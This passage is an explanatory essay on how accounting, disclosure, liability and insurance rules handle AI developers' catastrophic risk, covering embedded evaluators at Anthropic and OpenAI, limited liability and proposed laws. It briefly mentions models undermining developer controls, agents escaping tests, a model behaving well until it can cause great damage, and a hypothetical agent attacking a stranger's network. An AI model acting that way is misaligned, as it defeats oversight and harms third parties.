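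Managers sometimes overstate a provision in a year that is already bad, then reverse the excess to raise profit in a later weak year. Auditors therefore look for bias towards provisions that are too large as well as too small.

A safety threshold can create a similar temptation even when no provision depends on it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk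 from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One favorable choice of words doesn't prove bias, but an auditor would ask for the unrounded figure.

### Can a written estimate be kept out of court?

Managers may also worry about lawsuits. If a developer's finance department estimates that its chatbot seriously harmed 200 people, an injured user's lawyers would want to show that estimate to a jury. Three legal protections might help the developer, but none covers the whole problem.

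| Protection | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege in the United States | Confidential legal advice, and documents prepared for litigation | The underlying facts, such as logs and test results |
| The prejudice exemption in IAS 37 | Details in the notes that would seriously damage the company's position in a dispute | Internal documents that a court orders the company to hand over |
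| US protection for forward-looking statements | Many forecasts outside the accounts, if investors sue | Financial statements under US GAAP, initial public offerings, and claims by injured users |

Of the three, only privilege could keep the memo from the user's lawyers, and American courts have disagreed about how it applies to estimates made for the accounts. In 2009 an appeals court held that the protection for litigation documents didn't cover spreadsheets showing the chances that Textron, an aircraft maker, would lose various tax disputes, because Textron had prepared them for its accounts. A year later, a different appeals court held that Dow Chemical hadn't lost this protection for a document merely by showing it to its auditor. A developer therefore can't count on keeping an estimate secret just because lawyers helped to write it. If it also withholds the estimate from its auditor,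 the auditor may not have enough evidence to give a clean opinion.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that written records can reduce a developer's liability. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not carrying a working radio, although few other tugboats had one. Because courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common, a developer that documents its precautions and follows recognized voluntary standards has a better defense.

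This argument is convincing when the developer acted on what it found. If the developer recorded a danger and released the model anyway, those records would be the best evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues also rely on comparisons with nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, because courts have decided few cases about advanced AI.

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case for each major release, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Developers would also record any unexpected abilities found during training, and independent auditors would check the documents, as they do for aircraft software. These records would help a financial auditor establish when managers learned of a fault. Kierans and colleagues also want the government to cap the liability of certified developers, as it does for nuclear operators.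 A cap of $500 million would give the auditor an upper limit for its range of estimated liability, but victims might not receive full compensation.

### The outsiders who now work inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators' findings could give investors figures that don't come solely from managers, though both companies control some of what the evaluators publish.

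In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories, including customer data, privileged legal material and details of its models' design. METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

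In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

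OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

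Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks, OpenAI must approve each staff member, and they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of OpenAI's promise of employee-level access.

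### How evaluators differ from auditors

An auditor uses published standards to check figures the company has prepared, and listed companies must obtain the auditor's opinion. A safety evaluator investigates questions it has chosen or agreed with the developer, which gives it access voluntarily. An evaluator that objects to the terms can complain or leave, but an auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, which can quickly cause the company trouble with regulators and lenders.

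Auditors must also meet stricter independence rules. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail them, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a fair criticism of METR as a substitute for an auditor. However, financial auditors have their own conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, whereas Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

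The evaluators also measure different things from those a provision requires. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developer's controls. Neither study measures the number of injuries per million conversations. The studies are more useful for checking a company's risk factors, or its assumption that it won't have to withdraw a model.

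A financial auditor could still use an evaluator's report as evidence after considering the evaluator's competence and independence. The auditor might even learn more from the report than the public can, because it can ask the developer to show it the evidence the developer removed from the published version.

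## Can rules written for investors capture a catastrophe?

Accounting rules deal with what a company and its shareholders could lose. For a corrupted file or a single lawsuit, that loss is usually close to the total harm. But a catastrophe could cause losses far greater than the developer's entire value, and even a perfect audit wouldn't show the excess.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. (Anthropic was briefly worth more than twice that on its first day of trading.) The expected loss to society is $100 billion:

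0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Other people bear the remaining $90 billion. An expected loss of $10 billion is still plainly material, so the developer would have to warn its investors. But either a $2 trillion catastrophe or a $10 trillion one could leave investors with nothing, so the developer has no reason to tell them which is more likely.

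### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

The cap exists because shareholders have limited liability, so they don't have to pay the company's debts out of their own savings. If the claims exceed the company's assets, it goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left. A company that couldn't pay in full is called "judgment-proof", because victims gain little by winning a judgment against it.

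The victims would probably get much less than $1 trillion. Most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, and little of that value would survive a catastrophe. If the developer had $80 billion in cash and $20 billion of insurance, and nobody wanted to buy its models or data centers, the victims would recover one cent for every dollar they lost.

The cap may also make the company less careful. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains the economist Steven Shavell's argument that parties who can't pay in full will ignore any liability beyond their assets. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of catastrophe by spending $20 billion on security and testing. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 billion, but the shareholders' would fall by only $5 billion, so a board that thought only of shareholders wouldn't spend the money.

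Some boards have more freedom than that. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. They could defend spending the $20 billion. But the accounts would show only the cost, since most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many startups couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic were doubtful cases. The answer for Anthropic is out of date, since it raised $81.3 billion in November 2026. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and other problems distort developers' decisions more than being unable to pay damages does. That is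 plausible for a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for a $10 trillion one.

### What is left to disclose about extinction?

Extinction would leave nobody to make a claim and no company to pay it, so liability accounting cannot capture the loss. The risk of extinction also gives investors no financial reason to prefer one asset to another, because they would lose everything whether they held shares, government bonds or cash.

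The State of AI describes a warning of extinction as "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". The warning is arguably material because shareholders vote as well as buy and sell, and the Supreme Court's test of materiality came from a case about a vote. A shareholder voting on a developer's safety policy might consider the risk of extinction important. But a developer can't put a useful monetary value on extinction, and a warning that the world may end doesn't help shareholders judge whether the developer's policy is any good.

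It is more useful to report the steps that might lead to a catastrophe than the catastrophe itself. A developer can report that a model escaped from a test, that safeguards failed, or that the company delayed a release because it couldn't show the model was safe. Investors can check and compare these facts, and many of these events cost the developer money.

### Would investors suffer long before a catastrophe?

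A near miss could lead to new laws, frighten customers or force a developer to stop work, and each of these would affect shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show that more work is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position.

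Anthropic has since delayed the training of its next model, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week delay to its release would cost about $780 million at the third quarter's rate of sales:

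0.10 × $16.8 billion × (6 ÷ 13) ≈ $0.78 billion

The cost of a backlash could be much larger. If the $1 trillion developer faces a 10 per cent chance of restrictions that would halve its value, its shareholders' expected loss is $50 billion:

0.10 × $500 billion = $50 billion

That is five times their expected loss from the catastrophe itself, and it closes much of the gap. On these figures, investors have a strong reason to care about safety even if they consider only their own losses.

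One weakness of the argument is that it relies on smaller accidents coming first. Trout expects preventing large but survivable accidents to help prevent existential ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. But a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give investors no early warning.

Investors also lose money mainly when a near miss becomes public, so a developer can protect its share price by keeping incidents quiet as well as by preventing them. And a backlash would hit every developer, not just the careless one. Trout compares this with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. If five equal companies share the damage, each bears only a fifth of the harm its own carelessness does to the industry.

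### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a danger, so their behavior is useful evidence about extreme losses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes. It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers notes that Anthropic has also disclosed uncapped indemnities, so a contract could make it pay more than any policy would cover.

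The warning about capacity is plausible. Trout estimated that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover, and that American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover all losses. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about nine times that surplus. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover some of the worst harms an AI model might cause.

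Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. Trout saw more of these exclusions during 2025, and in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard American policy terms, filed a set of them. The large insurers AIG and Berkley filed their own. But Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) found that American insurers seldom used them. Prices for liability cover were falling, and an insurer that excluded AI risked losing customers to one that didn't. London's insurers hadn't followed, and one British underwriter said that the American exclusions dealt with chatbots but not effectively with agents.

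Many policies still don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers cover some AI risks and exclude others. Munich Re, for example, covers models whose performance declines over time, and Armilla covers harm from false answers. The study used insurers' public materials, so it doesn't show what they would pay on a claim.

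The danger that Leung and colleagues single out is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million:

1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million

If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than about $210 million. If all the companies use one model that would fail everywhere at once, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion and will otherwise pay nothing. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs nearly 50 times as much money in reserve in the second. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

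Insurance Insider's sources thought losses would more likely build up gradually across ordinary policies than come from a single disaster. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds software flaws quickly, cyber insurers first changed policy wordings and exclusions, not prices, according to Garlick (2026) in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*. Executives quoted in Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* thought the market was stable, though one admitted that "we haven't seen anything yet". When Anthropic published a warning about insurance, the head of cyber at the insurer Liberty called it "a signal", as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*.

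Insurers exclude wars and reactor accidents even when the chance is small, because the losses could be huge and occur together, so none of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The evidence does support Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover the worst outcome, and it gives investors reason to doubt any developer that offers its insurance as the answer to that risk.

### Can better disclosure restrain developers?

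Tomei and colleagues think that standardized disclosure would help investors, insurers and customers impose higher costs on risky developers. They give the example of commercial property, where insurers raised premiums on buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, and some owners replaced their roofs to bring the premiums down. They also see a role for government in setting up the system, and don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

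The method works best in cases like their example, where a storm damages the owner's own building and the premium reflects nearly all the harm. An AI catastrophe would mostly damage other people's property. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return in their formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody deliberately includes it. Better disclosure would therefore help investors estimate their own $10 billion, but it would give them no financial reason to count the other $90 billion.

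Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants developers to report that other part in a "Public Risk Statement". He and Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks, and he points out that several don't appear in Anthropic's prospectus. They include the cases of a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI. He argues that harms like these could eventually cost shareholders money too.

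His proposal has some basis in existing law, since Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served the people it affects. However, those people can't sue over a poor statement, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic has so far described its efforts rather than its results. His examples are also harms that have already happened. A statement about a possible $10 trillion accident would have all the measurement problems of investors' reports, even under European rules that count harm to outsiders for its own sake.

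The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has taken the opposite view. In December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. Atkins replied that the existing rules already cover material effects, and warned against writing detailed requirements for every new development. Many annual reports already contain vague AI warnings, and a new heading might just produce more of them, which gives his view some support. His argument is weaker for incidents, because a company can't easily copy another's account of how many times its agents escaped. A narrow rule on incidents would therefore be less likely to produce boilerplate than a broad one on AI risk.

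Atkins disagrees with Tomei and colleagues mainly about how well investors understand their own losses. Neither position would make a developer pay for losses suffered by people other than investors.

### Laws that would turn the danger into recorded costs

A government could bring more of the harm into a company's accounts without changing the accounting rules. Accountants record what the law makes a company pay, so if the law made it pay for more of the harm, its reported profit would fall.

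| Law | What the developer would have to pay for | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for a model's unintended acts | Harm to outsiders | More provisions, and earlier ones |
| Compulsory insurance | Cover against a future accident | A premium every year, even without an accident |
| Extra damages for near misses | A share of the catastrophe that might have happened | Much larger provisions for small accidents |
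| California's frontier AI law | Failing to report or to follow its own safety framework | Penalties of up to $1 million each |

Early court rulings have often held the company that uses a model liable rather than the company that built it, as in Air Canada's case. Insurance Insider contrasts that case with one in Georgia, where a court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely accused a man of embezzlement.

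Two American proposals would shift more of the cost to developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

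Suppose an agent attacks a stranger's network and causes $200 million of damage, and the developer's lawyers put the chance of losing at 40 per cent because the victim must prove carelessness. The developer records no liability and describes the case in its notes. If a new law removed the need to prove carelessness and raised the chance to 85 per cent, the developer would record a liability under both IFRS and US GAAP. Its expected cost would rise from $80 million to $170 million. To apply, the law would normally have to be in force before the attack, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

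Europe is closer to a change of this kind. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective model won't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't rely on it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after AI agents caused harm during tests.

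Liability laws can't make a company pay more than it has, so they would raise the company's costs from a $200 million accident far more reliably than from a $10 trillion one.

**Compulsory insurance.** Insurance premiums are the one ordinary way to charge the cost of a future accident against this year's profit. If a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that uses up $20 billion of cover, the insurer expects to pay $200 million a year. It might charge $300 million to cover its own costs and risk as well, which the developer would record as an expense each year. If safety work halved the chance of an accident and the insurer could verify this, the premium might fall to $150 million, and the saving would increase the developer's reported profit.

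Trout argues that a government would have to make such insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay. Trout proposes a specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, that would cover only catastrophic risks. Each developer would be banned from using an insurer that it owns outright. The ban also makes sense for accounting, because a group's accounts cancel out payments between its own companies, so the premium would disappear from them.

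Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes nuclear power as its model. Nuclear operators are liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and must carry insurance. American operators must also contribute after a sufficiently costly accident at another operator's reactor. If AI developers had the same duty, one might have to record a provision for a disaster caused by a competitor's model.

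The paper proposes setting the limit well above what a developer could pay on its own, which seemed more feasible in 2024. Anthropic's share sale alone raised four times the $20 billion that Trout considers insurable, so a limit above what Anthropic could pay would now far exceed what insurers could cover. The premium would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. An insurer that guessed 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would charge a tenth as much.

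**Extra damages for near misses.** The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed the most direct way of charging developers for harm they could never pay for. Under his plan, which Trout discusses in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), courts would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that are correlated with uninsurable ones. Suppose one in 10,000 accidents of a certain kind would grow into the $10 trillion catastrophe, and victims could recover at most $1 trillion of that. A court would add $900 million to the damages for each smaller accident:

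$9 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $900 million

A $10 million claim would become a $910 million one, and the developer would have to record it once a loss was probable. This would bring the missing $90 billion into the accounts one accident at a time. But a jury would have to decide whether the risk was one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the second figure would reduce the extra damages to $9 million. Trout also doubts that courts could always find smaller accidents that are a good guide to the worst ones.

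Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Trout concedes that governments, too, would be unable to pay damages if the risk is existential. Developers would record the fee much like any other levy, whether or not the government could cover the loss.

California's frontier AI law, already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The past event that creates the obligation is the developer's own failure to comply, so it could owe a penalty for a late report even if the incident hurt nobody. Breaking a published promise can also create a legal obligation, even if the promise itself created none under accounting rules.

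The fines are small. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would need 50 violations, each fined at the maximum, to reach the bottom of its auditor's materiality range, and the fine doesn't grow with the size of the catastrophe. The reports may matter more than the fines, because a state that learns of an incident within 15 days can investigate while the logs still exist, and its findings could help victims sue.
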